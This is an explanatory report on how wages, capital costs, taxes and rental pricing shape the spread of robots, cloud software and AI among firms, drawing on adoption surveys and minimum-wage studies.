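# How labor costs and capital costs shape the pace of AI deployment

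## What decides whether a firm replaces labor with a machine?

Labor costs are the wages, payroll taxes and benefits an employer pays, plus the expense of finding and training staff. Capital costs are what it pays to have equipment or software do the same work. Economists expect the balance between the two to influence how quickly a new technology spreads, since a machine that costs more than a worker paid $12 an hour may cost less than a worker paid $18. This reasoning applies to threshing machines, welding robots and, in principle, artificial intelligence (AI), which for most firms now means language models and software agents that write code, answer customers and process documents.

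People often confuse adoption, diffusion and automation. Adoption is a firm's first use of a technology, however small. Diffusion is the technology's spread across firms and tasks. Automation is a narrower term for having a machine or program do a task that a worker used to do. A law firm that buys its partners an AI subscription has adopted AI, but it may not have automated any tasks.

### The comparison, task by task

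Much recent economic work on automation starts from a model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University, in which a firm's output depends on a list of tasks. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) uses the example of producing a car, which requires designing it, procuring the parts, assembling them and welding them. The firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, depending on which does it more cheaply.

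Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, write the condition as the share of cost that a robot saves:

π = 1 − (γL × R) / (γM × W)

Here W is the yearly wage, R is the yearly cost of the robot, and γL and γM are the amounts of the task that one worker and one robot complete in a year. Firms do not adopt the robot when π is negative, so automation requires R/γM < W/γL, meaning that the robot's full cost per unit of work must be below the worker's. Pay alone therefore doesn't determine whether a firm automates, since doubling both a worker's wage and output leaves W/γL unchanged.

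Cost matters only for tasks that a machine can do. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each industry has a technical limit, and people do the tasks beyond it whatever their wages. Better technology moves that limit. Within it, wages and interest rates change decisions only for tasks near the break-even point, the wage or machine cost at which the firm is indifferent between a worker and a machine. In *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) conclude that automating one of these marginal tasks displaces the worker but adds almost nothing to productivity, because the firm was nearly indifferent between the two.

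Changes in wages or machine costs affect the pace of diffusion only to the extent that many tasks are close to break-even. If a machine does a task at a tenth of the worker's cost, a 10% rise or fall in wages doesn't change the firm's decision. Measured AI costs matter so much because they help show how many tasks are that close.

In the model, a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within a task. Restrepo defends this assumption for narrow tasks such as welding car parts, and notes that it can be relaxed to allow for machines that still need people to tend them or customers who prefer dealing with a human. Fornino (2021) keeps the assumption but finds that labor can still survive because it is more flexible. An employer can cut workers' hours in a slack month but has to keep paying for an idle robot.

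### What a machine costs per year

A wage is a yearly figure and a purchase price is not, so the comparison needs a way to turn one into the other. Economists use the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of holding a machine. Leaving taxes aside for the moment:

c = p(r + d − g)

- p is the machine's purchase price.
- r is the required return, meaning the interest on a loan or the return the firm gives up by tying its own money in the machine. Many firms set a hurdle rate, a minimum return that an investment must promise before they approve it, and a firm that does so puts that rate in the place of r.
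- d is the depreciation rate, the share of its value that the machine loses each year through wear.
- g is the expected yearly change in the price of such machines.

The formula goes back to work by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson in 1967. The course notes *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derive it by comparing two ways to invest. An investor can leave money in the bank at rate r, or buy a machine, rent it out for a year and resell it. For both to pay equally well, the rent must cover the lost interest and the wear, less any gain in the machine's price. The calculation must treat inflation consistently. Fazzari (1987), in *Tax Reform and Investment*, assumes that machine prices rise along with all other prices, so only the part of the interest rate above expected inflation counts as a cost.

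For computing equipment, the minus sign in front of g may be the most important part of the formula. When firms expect machine prices to fall, g is negative, so subtracting it raises the user cost. A firm that buys today will own a machine that a competitor can get for less next year, and the loss in resale value is as real a cost as wear.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the required return is 8%, depreciation is 15% and the firm expects the machine's price to stay the same. The user cost is $23,000 a year. The machine does half the work of a job that costs the firm $50,000 a year, so it replaces $25,000 of labor and saves $2,000 a year, or 8% of that labor cost. Each of the other rows below changes one of these assumptions.

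| Case | Yearly machine cost | Labor it replaces | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $23,000 | $25,000 | $2,000 |
| Wage up 10% | $23,000 | $27,500 | $4,500 |
| Required return up one point, to 9% | $24,000 | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| Hurdle rate of 12% | $27,000 | $25,000 | −$2,000 |
| Firm expects machine prices to fall 10% a year | $33,000 | $25,000 | −$8,000 |

The wage rise more than doubles the saving, and the one-point rise in r halves it. A 4% wage rise would cancel the effect of the rise in r. That rise matters less for a machine that wears out quickly, because depreciation makes up more of its cost. This firm buys the machine in all of the first three rows, so neither change alters its decision. Either change can alter the decision, though, at a firm where the machine would do less of the job. If the machine would do only 45% of the job, buying it loses the firm $500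 a year before the wage rise and saves $1,750 after it. At 47%, a saving of $500 becomes a loss of $500 when r goes up.

In the last row, the firm is better off waiting. If prices fall by 10% a year, the yearly cost drops to $29,700, then $26,730, then $24,057, and after three years buying the machine becomes worthwhile, even though nothing about the worker or the machine's abilities has changed. Rapid progress in equipment can therefore delay purchases, at least among firms that have to own their equipment.

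### Taxes and installation

A corporate income tax takes part of what the machine earns, but the firm gets some of that back by deducting the machine's cost from its taxable profit. The deduction is worth more the sooner the firm can take it. Bonus depreciation raises its value by letting firms deduct much or all of an investment's cost in the first year. An investment tax credit more directly refunds part of the price. Fazzari estimated that the repeal of the American credit in the 1986 tax reform would by itself raise the yearly cost of equipment by an average of 2.4 percentage points. On the $100,000 machine that is $2,400 a year, more than the whole saving in the starting case. A cut in the corporate tax rate has a less certain effect, because it lets the firm keep more of the machine's earnings but also makes its deductions worth less. Fazzari also estimated that the cut from 46% to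 34% in the same reform left the cost of equipment almost unchanged.

Taxes on labor widen the gap between what a job costs the employer and what the worker takes home. Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective American tax rate on labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, depending on how much workers value the health and pension benefits that come with a job. Even the low end is well above the rate on software and equipment, which they put at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

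The list price of a robot doesn't include installation, programming or maintenance. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to the specialist firms that do this work, so the hardware accounts for about a third.

Even a modest installation cost can reverse the decision in the example. Suppose the firm must spend $10,000 once to fit the machine into its workflow, and that this investment loses its value as the machine wears out. At the same 23% annual rate, it adds $2,300 a year. The machine then costs $25,300 a year, compared with $25,000 for labor, so the firm keeps the worker.

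The installation, unlike the machine, has no resale value, so the wage that justifies buying a machine is higher than the wage that justifies keeping one. For a firm that hasn't bought yet, the machine saves money only if the wage is above $50,600. A firm that has already paid for installation compares only the $23,000 with the wage, and keeps using the machine unless the wage drops below $46,000. Between those two wages, whether a firm uses a machine depends on whether it has already installed one. Firms that automate during a temporary period of high wages can therefore stay automated after wages fall.

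### Why a higher wage can lower investment

When labor becomes relatively more expensive, a firm that keeps its output fixed shifts some tasks to machines, which economists call the substitution effect. But there is also a scale effect. Higher wages raise the firm's costs, and it passes some of the increase on in its prices. Customers then buy less, so the firm needs less of every input, including machines.

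Which one wins depends on elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. For a competitive industry in which doubling all inputs doubles output, a standard result in the theory of factor demand gives the percentage change in machines for each 1% rise in wages as

s × (σ − η)

where s is labor's share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor, and η is the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in the product's price. Take s = 0.6 and σ = 0.5. If customers barely react to price, with η = 0.2, a 10% wage rise increases the stock of machines by 1.8%. If they react strongly, with η = 1, the same wage rise reduces it by 3%. Low values of σ are plausible: Restrepo notes that it may well be below one, and points to studies that estimate it there.

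The two effects can also work in opposite directions within a single firm. After a wage rise, a restaurant chain might switch to touchscreen ordering and close a tenth of its branches. A larger share of its tasks would then be automated, but its total spending on equipment may have fallen. A study that measures investment and one that counts automated tasks could both correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same chain.

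When machines become more expensive, firms buy fewer of them, both because they use more labor in place of machines and because they produce less. The effect on employment is uncertain, since substitution increases it and lower output reduces it.

### Building, renting and using AI

A manufacturer that installs a robot usually makes one decision about one asset. With AI, several parties each make part of that decision, and a change in costs affects each of them differently.

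Someone first has to build the computing capacity, and much of that falls to hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent it out on the largest scale. The user cost formula fits them well because they buy and finance chips and buildings, which lose value over time and bring tax deductions. Interest rates and equipment prices affect them directly, but office workers' wages matter to them only through their guess about how much AI other firms will want.

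AI also has a rental price, which software companies pay for chip time and final users pay as a subscription or a fee per use. This price reflects the inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model to do a piece of work. According to the encyclopedia entry *user cost*, statistical agencies often use rent as their measure of user cost where a rental market exists. In the long run, a competitive provider's rent should cover the financing, wear and expected fall in price of its equipment, as well as power and staff.

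In the short run, rents can differ greatly from that. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, found that the price of Amazon Web Services' basic computing product fell about 7% per year from 2009 to 2016. Amazon Web Services is the largest provider of cloud computing, or computing power rented over the internet. Most of the decline came after the start of 2014, the year Microsoft and Google began posting their own prices, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that competition was part of the cause. Scarcity raises rents. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius was raising its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17% to 21% from October 1, 2026.

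Finally, the firm that uses AI buys little capital of its own. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, describe how the cloud turned information technology from a fixed cost into a mostly variable one, so that a failed project no longer leaves a firm with equipment it cannot use. Suppose the machine in the example were a subscription at $23,000 a year. A 10% wage rise would widen the saving as before. A one-point rise in interest rates would not change the saving until the provider changed its price, and a provider whose chips are already in place may have no reason to do so. Expected price cuts would no longer be a reason to wait either, because a subscriber who starts today gets next year's lower price too. The firm would still have to pay to fit AI into its work and train people to use it. As with installation, it pays this cost up front and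 cannot recover it by resale.

Policies that make ownership cheaper can therefore fail to encourage a rented technology, or even slow its adoption. *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?* (DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues, 2024) examines a British tax allowance, introduced in 2008, that let firms deduct equipment purchases from taxable profits up to a ceiling. Cloud services did not qualify. Firms that stood to gain invested far more in equipment, but their rate of cloud adoption was 17 percentage points lower, when the average rate was 28%. DeStefano and colleagues roughly estimate that AI use in Britain would have been 30% higher without the allowance. Their data end in 2019, when few firms used AI, so that figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect today, though its direction matches the theory.

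### Two ways to isolate the effect of a cost

DeStefano and colleagues reached this result using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If adoption rises from 10% to 18% of firms in the affected group and from 10% to 15% in the other, the estimated effect is three percentage points. The method assumes that adoption would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy. Firms also must not be able to choose their group, so DeStefano and colleagues sorted them by what they had invested before the government announced the allowance. Most importantly, the method requires a group that the policy didn't affect. A rise in the central bank's interest rate affects every firm in the country at once, so its effect is much harder to measure this way.

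Researchers often study minimum wages with border comparisons, which look at firms in adjacent counties on either side of a state line. These counties tend to share a regional economy, so a gap that opens between them after one state raises its minimum wage probably comes from the law. Border comparisons are less reliable when workers commute across the line or employers on the other side match the higher pay. They can also miss automation that a company adopts nationwide. If a restaurant chain responds to one state's wage law by putting ordering kiosks in all its branches, both sides of the border automate together, and the comparison shows no effect.

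## How fast have robots, business software and AI spread, and among which firms?

If labor costs alone set the pace of automation, machines would spread fastest where workers are most expensive. This is easiest to check for robots, because manufacturers sell them as individual units and the industry publishes a count every year.

### Robots

In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in use rose 9% to 5 million. It has more than doubled in seven years, growing just over 10% a year. This is steady growth in a technology that dates from 1961, when General Motors put the first industrial robot to work.

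Countries are usually compared by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The world average in 2025 was 152, or one robot for every 66 factory workers. The densities below come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade-press article on the federation's data. The installation figures come directly from the federation.

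| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 469 | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 452 | 36,200 | −19% |
| United States | 323 | 38,500 | +12% |
| China | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |

Wages explain some of the differences in robot density between countries. Within North America, density is higher where pay is higher. In *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, the International Federation of Robotics reports 2024 densities of 307 in the United States, 241 in Canada and 62 in Mexico.

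The pattern does not hold among rich countries. The Conference Board, an American business research group, put the cost of an hour of manufacturing labor in 2016 at about $43 in Germany and $39 in the United States, but only about $27 in Singapore, $26 in Japan and $23 in South Korea. All three Asian countries have more robots per worker than the United States, and Singapore, with 873, is second only to South Korea. Denmark's labor cost more than Germany's, but its density is 352. Finland's labor cost about the same as America's, but its density is 183, below China's. These wage figures are nine years older than the densities, but Korean labor costs would have had to rise almost 90% relative to German ones to match them.

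Much of the difference between countries probably comes from what they make. Car and electronics plants have many tasks that robots can do, and South Korea has many of both kinds of plant. In Brazil, robot installations rose 38% in 2025, to almost 4,300, and the car industry accounted for the whole increase. The federation thinks the most likely reason is investment by Chinese carmakers, which has little to do with any change in Brazilian wages.

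Robot density hasn't grown faster where wages are higher, either. Since 2020 it has risen 147% in China, 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America. Density can grow quickly at any wage level in a country that starts with few robots, and China's wages, robot makers and industrial policy were all changing during those years. The federation expects new factories in high-wage countries to add to demand, though as a trade association it has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

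Density is also less reliable than it looks because it depends on counts of both workers and robots. An earlier edition, the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years*, ranked China third. China fell far down the list after the federation switched to updated Chinese labor data, and it now ranks 19th. Wiley Industry News (2026) gave South Korea's density for 2024 as 1,220, a seventh higher than the figure for 2025. A revision is the more plausible cause, since South Korea installed 30,000 robots in between and is unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of its stock. Comparing densities across editions can therefore show a false trend.

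### Cloud software

Statisticians can't count units of software as they count robots, so they ask firms whether they use it. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, regularly asks firms with at least ten employees whether they pay for cloud services. The share that do was 19% in 2014, 21% in 2016, 26% in 2018, 36% in 2020, 41% in 2021 and 45% in 2023. It took seven years to double. The figures before 2020 include Britain.

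Falling prices alone do not easily explain the slow start. Most of the fall in Amazon's cloud prices that Byrne and colleagues measured came after the start of 2014, yet the share of European firms using the cloud rose by only two percentage points in the next two years. It rose fastest between 2018 and 2021, a period that includes the pandemic, when many firms suddenly needed their staff to work from home. Lower prices may well have encouraged existing users to buy more, but that would not appear in a count of adopters.

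Eurostat also asks firms about AI, and found that 8% used it in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. AI use rose 12 points in two years, while cloud use took six years to rise 17 points from a higher starting point. Arriving after the cloud helped AI spread, because a firm that already keeps its documents online and rents its software can try a language model for the price of a subscription.

### Why surveys disagree about AI

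About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at around 70%, based on a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The higher figure is also the older one, and because AI use has been growing, the difference in dates makes the gap harder to explain.

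One possible reason is that surveys weight firms differently. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, while other surveys give more weight to firms with more employees. This can change the result a great deal. In an economy with 90 firms of five workers each and ten firms of 500 workers each, if a fifth of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI, then 27% of firms use it, but those firms employ 84% of all workers.

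In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analyze survey answers from about 5,000 firms in December 2025. They also find that around 70% of firms use AI when firms are weighted by economic importance, such as number of employees. But even among firms with fewer than ten employees, the share is about 60%. Counting every firm equally could therefore lower the result by about ten points at most, far too little to bring it down to a quarter.

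The definition of use makes a much bigger difference. In Ferrando and colleagues' survey, a third of firms reported "very infrequent use or use in pilot projects/experimentally". Counting only firms that reported moderate or significant use reduces the share of users from about 70% to 38%. Only 7% reported significant use.

Eurostat found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI. In the same year, 65% of the firms with 10 to 50 employees in Ferrando and colleagues' survey reported some use. Most of the firms Eurostat counts are that size, and the countries overlap, so weighting and geography cannot explain much of the difference. The wording of the questions probably explains much of it. Eurostat asks about a list of specific technologies, while Ferrando and colleagues explicitly invite firms to count an experiment. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past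 two weeks, which excludes pilots that ended earlier.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives of American companies around the end of 2025 and asked a third kind of question, whether the firm had spent money on AI. An earlier version of the paper reported that 59% of firms had invested in AI during 2025 and that 85% expected to in 2026. A firm whose staff use only free chatbots would count as a user in most surveys but not in this one. But the median company in the sample has 118 employees, far more than a typical American business, and the percentages are unweighted.

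| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | American businesses of all sizes | Use in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Use of at least one listed technology | 20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2025–26 | Firms in four countries | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | About 70% |
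| Ferrando and colleagues, December 2025 | Firms in 12 euro area countries | Any use, including experiments | About 70% |
| The same survey | The same firms | Moderate or significant use | 38% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, 2025 | American companies, mostly mid-sized | Spending money on AI | 59% |

Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", and their spending figures support that description. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. Median spending per employee was $357 at the smaller firms and $258 at the larger ones. Either sum is less than 1% of the $50,000 annual labor cost in the earlier example. Across the whole sample, median planned spending was $35,000, but a few very large spenders raised the mean to $8.3 million.

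Yotzov and colleagues found that over two-thirds of executives regularly use AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They also found that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

Most AI spending goes on renting, whereas in the 1990s firms bought their own computers and software. Subscriptions, services and training make up about 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at larger ones, while hardware accounts for 7% and 13%. During the 1990s boom, growth in capital per worker contributed roughly as much to productivity growth as all other improvements together. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that it accounts for only about 15% of the productivity growth that the firms in their survey attribute to AI. A tax break for buying equipment, like the British one that DeStefano and colleagues studied, would apply to only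 a small part of what a typical firm spends on AI.

### Reasons firms give for not using AI

Ferrando and colleagues asked firms that didn't use AI, or didn't use it significantly, for their two main reasons. Baslandze and colleagues gave firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 a longer list of possible reasons. Cost did not rank near the top in either survey.

| Reason | Euro area firms without significant use | American firms that had not invested |
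|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or training | 25% | 36% |
| Privacy, data or ethical concerns | 19% | 36% |
| Incompatible with existing systems | 19% | not an option |
| Not useful, or not applicable to the industry | 16% | 21% |
| Distrust of results, or uncertain capabilities | 13% | 33% |
| Technology too immature | not an option | 42% |
| Too expensive, or costs exceed benefits | 9% | 18% |

Cost ranked last of the six reasons in the European survey and sixth of ten in the American one. The remaining American answers, each below 15%, were bias, lack of data, being unimpressed with the technology, and restrictions on its use. The two columns aren't directly comparable because the European column includes firms that already use AI to some extent.

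These answers are good evidence that the price of a subscription rarely stops a firm from starting to use AI, but weaker evidence that cost in the wider sense doesn't matter. Training staff takes paid hours, and making AI work with an old accounting system takes a consultant or an engineer. These are installation costs, as in the earlier example, but a manager who names one of them may not also tick the box for expense. Some firms that call AI "not useful" may also have compared its benefits with its price. Finally, the reasons come from all the firms that hold back, while a change in wages or prices would affect only those close to the break-even point.

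Firms report different obstacles as they get further with adopting AI. In the euro area countries where AI use is most common, 23% of firms cite incompatibility with existing systems, compared with 19% in the euro area as a whole. Large firms cite this more often than small ones, probably because they have more old software. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 23% say they see no use for AI, compared with 8% of large firms.

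*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper based on data from more than 12,000 European and American firms, concludes that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% on average. The gain depends on what else the firm pays for. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, an extra percentage point of spending on workforce training amplified AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%, and an extra point on software and data infrastructure amplified it by 2.4%. A firm that budgets only for the subscription will therefore underestimate what it needs to spend, and one that skips the training may not earn back what it spends on AI.

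Ferrando and colleagues found that firms pay for AI mainly with their own funds. Among small and medium-sized firms, bank loans are associated with both current AI use and plans to invest in it. Among large firms, they have no significant link to planned AI investment. If higher interest rates directly slow AI adoption, the effect is most likely to appear among smaller borrowers.

Executives also gave labor costs modest weight as a reason for adopting AI. When Baslandze and colleagues asked them to rate motives from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important), cutting labor costs averaged 2.0, compared with 2.9 for improving production efficiency and 2.7 for improving labor productivity. But producing the same output with fewer hours both raises labor productivity and cuts labor costs, and executives may prefer to describe it as a productivity improvement.

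An experiment in the European survey shows that firms can change their investment plans without any change in costs. Baumann and colleagues, whose results Ferrando and colleagues report, asked firms to estimate what share of their competitors had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, and the average guess across the sample was too low by around 18 percentage points. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Those firms planned to devote nearly two percentage points more of their total investment to AI than the others did, a sizable difference given that the average plan was 9%. Because the half was chosen at random, differences in wages, interest rates or type of firm can't explain the gap. However, the experiment measured only plans, which firms may not carry out.

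### Which firms adopt, and whether high wages are the reason

In the euro area, 87% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with about 60% of those with fewer than ten. But only 7% to 8% of firms in each size class make significant use of it. A pilot in one department is enough to make a firm a user, and a large firm has more departments where somebody might start one. Size seems to help much less with building AI into most of the firm's work.

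The kind of work a firm does matters more for how heavily it uses AI. In information technology, communications and research, 91% of euro area firms use AI and 28% use it significantly, compared with 66% and 4% in construction. Census Bureau figures show a similar divide in the United States, where more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI but only a quarter of all businesses do. Firms founded around or after late 2022, when advanced chatbots arrived, are also heavier users, presumably because they had no old systems to replace.

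Adopters also tend to be more productive and pay better, according to Yotzov and colleagues, as cited by Ferrando and colleagues. The BIS paper also finds higher wages at firms that use AI. This correlation is consistent with the cost comparison, since a machine saves more when the worker is expensive, but it has at least three other possible explanations.

The first is that highly paid people often do work that AI happens to be good at. A software company might pay its workers $120,000 a year and a cleaning company $35,000. Language models can write code but not mop floors, so the software company would adopt AI first even if both paid the same.

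Causation can also run from AI to wages. If AI makes workers more productive, the firm may share part of the gain with them or hire more skilled people, and a later survey would then show high pay at firms that use AI. Finally, good management, skilled staff and modern software can both raise wages and make AI easier to adopt. Ferrando and colleagues cite Calvino, Costa and Haerle, who found that the productivity advantage of AI adopters shrinks once researchers account for the skills and technology that firms already had.

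High productivity also weakens the argument that higher pay leads firms to automate. Under Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition, a firm has no extra reason to automate if its workers' pay is higher only in proportion to their output.

The BIS paper tries to estimate how AI affects productivity and employment, but not how wages affect AI adoption. It matches European firms with similar American ones and uses the American firms' adoption rates to predict AI use in Europe. Good management at a German manufacturer should not affect AI adoption in Ohio, so the predicted part of the manufacturer's AI use should be free of that influence. The estimates could still be wrong if something else, such as a worldwide boom in an industry, raises both American adoption and European productivity.

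To answer that question, researchers need cases where wages rose for reasons unrelated to a firm's technology, management or staff skills. Minimum wage increases come closer to this than anything in the adoption surveys.

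## Do minimum-wage increases lead employers to automate?

Minimum-wage increases come from outside the firm, and the United States has had many. The federal minimum rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009. By July 2025, 30 states and the District of Columbia had higher minimums, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

States may raise their minimum wages when business is good and firms are investing anyway. Most researchers therefore compare neighboring areas across a state border, or compare firms that employ many minimum-wage workers with firms that employ few.

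Economists long assumed that the lowest-paid jobs were not worth automating because the labor was so cheap. *Automation and Polarization* (2026), an LMU Munich interview with the economist Jonas Loebbing about his research with Acemoglu, suggests that firms may automate middle-paid work first because automating it is most profitable, and not only because the work is routine. A higher minimum wage raises the cost of the lowest-paid labor, which could bring automating some of those jobs closer to breaking even.

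### Robots in American factories

The most direct American evidence on robots comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*. They used confidential Census Bureau records on about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021. They counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing industrial robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland, as Lichtenberg reports in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (2026).

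One study found that a 10% higher minimum wage made a firm about 8% more likely to adopt robots, relative to the average adoption rate. Among firms in adjacent counties on either side of a state line, the figure was 8.4%. The result held when the study accounted for each firm's size, age and industry, and for state right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that require workers to pay union fees.

A firm with one factory can't automate on both sides of a border, so studying only single-factory firms removes one weakness of border comparisons. But it also excludes companies with several plants, including the big carmakers, which are among the heaviest users of robots.

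The 8% increase is relative to the mean, so if 1% of firms would otherwise adopt robots, a 10% higher minimum wage would raise that share to 1.08%, an increase of 0.08 percentage points. For scale, *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) cites a 2018 survey of more than 850,000 American firms in which 1.3% used robotics. In the paper's own German data for the same year, 8.2% of manufacturing plants used robots.

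| Adoption rate without the increase | Added by a 10% higher minimum wage | Extra adopters per 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (hypothetical) | 0.04 points | 4 |
| 1.3% (American firms using robotics, 2018) | 0.10 points | 10 |
| 8.2% (German manufacturing plants using robots, 2018) | 0.66 points | 66 |

These rates are benchmarks. The average rate in the American sample is probably near the top of the table, because the records start in 1992, when robots were rarer, and cover single-site firms that imported robots directly. Even a jump from $7.25 to $15, a 107% rise, would lift a rate of 1.3% only to about 2.4% if the effect grew in proportion, and a straight-line projection that far is little more than a guess. According to the economics blog econlife (2026), the researchers worry that their average estimate is too low for today because robot adoption sped up in the later years of the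 data.

If minimum-wage workers account for a tenth of a manufacturer's payroll, a 10% higher minimum adds only 1% to its labor costs, so an 8% rise in adoption would be a strong response. Perhaps many firms were already close to breaking even on adoption, the increase also raised the pay of workers just above the minimum, or firms expected further increases. A difference between the two sides of the border that the controls didn't capture could also contribute.

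Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to jobs after firms adopted robots. Robert Seamans, a co-author, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful".

### What import records miss

Customs data record who imported a robot, which is often not the firm that uses it. Deng and colleagues point out that customs forms can misclassify goods and that importers resell robots domestically. A small manufacturer may well buy its robot from a specialist installer or from the American branch of a Japanese robot maker. The import record then lists the seller, and the factory appears to have no robots. Customs data also omit robots made in the United States.

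These gaps distort the 8% estimate less than the estimate in percentage points. Suppose 100 firms adopt robots on the low-wage side of a border and 108 on the high-wage side, and customs data catch half of each group. The researchers would count 50 and 54 firms, which is still an 8% difference, but they would measure only half the true effect in percentage points.

The 8% estimate would be wrong if the missing share differed between the two sides. A higher minimum wage may lead mainly smaller firms to buy their first robot, and smaller firms are probably more likely to buy from a local seller. The estimate would then be too low. It could also be too high, because a machinery maker that imports robots to build into the production lines it sells would count as an adopter.

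### Computers in shops, hotels and restaurants

Hotels, restaurants and shops employ about half of American minimum-wage workers, so a wage floor should affect them more than factories. In *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, Dai and Qiu (2024) studied these businesses' information technology (IT) budgets. They used data from the Aberdeen Group, a marketing company that interviews IT staff at workplaces across the country. Dai and Qiu chose 13 state increases of at least 25 cents an hour and compared workplaces in border counties with workplaces just across the state line, where the minimum wage stayed the same throughout an eight-year window.

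Before the increases, IT budgets averaged 2.289% of revenue. Afterwards, that share rose by 0.512 percentage points relative to workplaces across the border, an increase of 22.4%. Budgets on both sides of the border had moved in parallel beforehand, as difference-in-differences requires. The gap opened in the first year and lasted through the third. Depending on the method, it was between $10,328 and $66,808 per workplace per year. Employment was 2.7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

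These percentages amount to small changes in a single workplace. Dai and Qiu estimate that the increases led to 0.051 more computers per employee, or about two more per workplace. This implies a workplace of roughly 40 people, where a 2.7% fall in employment is about one job.

The upper end of the budget range is hard to believe. States that raised their minimum wage between 2013 and 2018 did so by an average of 50 cents at a time. If all 40 people worked full time at the minimum, a 50-cent increase would add about $40,000 a year to payroll. Spending an extra $10,000 on IT is a plausible response, but $67,000 is more than the wage increase would cost. Spending that much might make sense for a business that expected several more increases.

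Consistent with the theory, budgets rose more in industries with many low-wage or routine jobs, and at workplaces with few computers or low revenue per employee. Low output per worker makes each unit of work expensive, so a machine is more likely to do it for less.

The effect was concentrated in workplaces whose parent company had 50 to 499 employees, and was much weaker in smaller and larger companies. A family restaurant may have too few staff to justify the cost of a new system. A large chain has probably bought the obvious systems already. It may also buy for the whole country at once, which a border comparison would miss. However, Dai and Qiu found no significant sign that increases in one state affected budgets at the same company's workplaces elsewhere.

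IT spending is an imprecise measure of automation. Spending rose on hardware, software, services and communications, and some of it might have paid for a faster connection or a better payroll system. The best evidence that machines replaced people is that employment fell most in the industries with the most routine work, but the study includes no direct observations of tasks moving from workers to computers.

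### Inferring automation from lost jobs

In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2017) examined whether low-skilled workers hold fewer automatable jobs after a minimum-wage increase. Their main estimate, as quoted in Mother Jones' *New Study Suggests Minimum Wage Increases Have Small Effect on Blue-Collar Jobs*, is that a $1 increase lowers the share of automatable jobs by 0.43 percentage points.

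Mother Jones puts automatable jobs at about 30% of the total, so the share would fall to about 29.6%, a loss of one automatable job in 70. The magazine argues that even this overstates the harm, since only 12% of the affected workers became unemployed and the others found different work. But it also understates the effect by multiplying the 0.43 points by 30% to get 0.13 points, when the 0.43 points are already a share of all low-skilled jobs.

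Aaronson and Phelan (2019) found a similar pattern within low-wage work. According to Dai and Qiu's summary, occupations that technology can replace lost employment share after state minimum-wage increases, while occupations in which people work alongside technology gained it.

To read these shifts as automation, one has to assume that machines took over the work. Using shares makes the assumption safer, because a business that simply shrinks should lose jobs of every kind. But routine jobs can disappear in other ways:

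- Businesses that rely heavily on routine jobs may lose more customers than other businesses when prices rise. The national share of such jobs then falls even if no firm buys a machine.
- An employer can hand the work to its customers, as self-service gas stations do. That takes some equipment, but the machine doesn't do the attendant's job.
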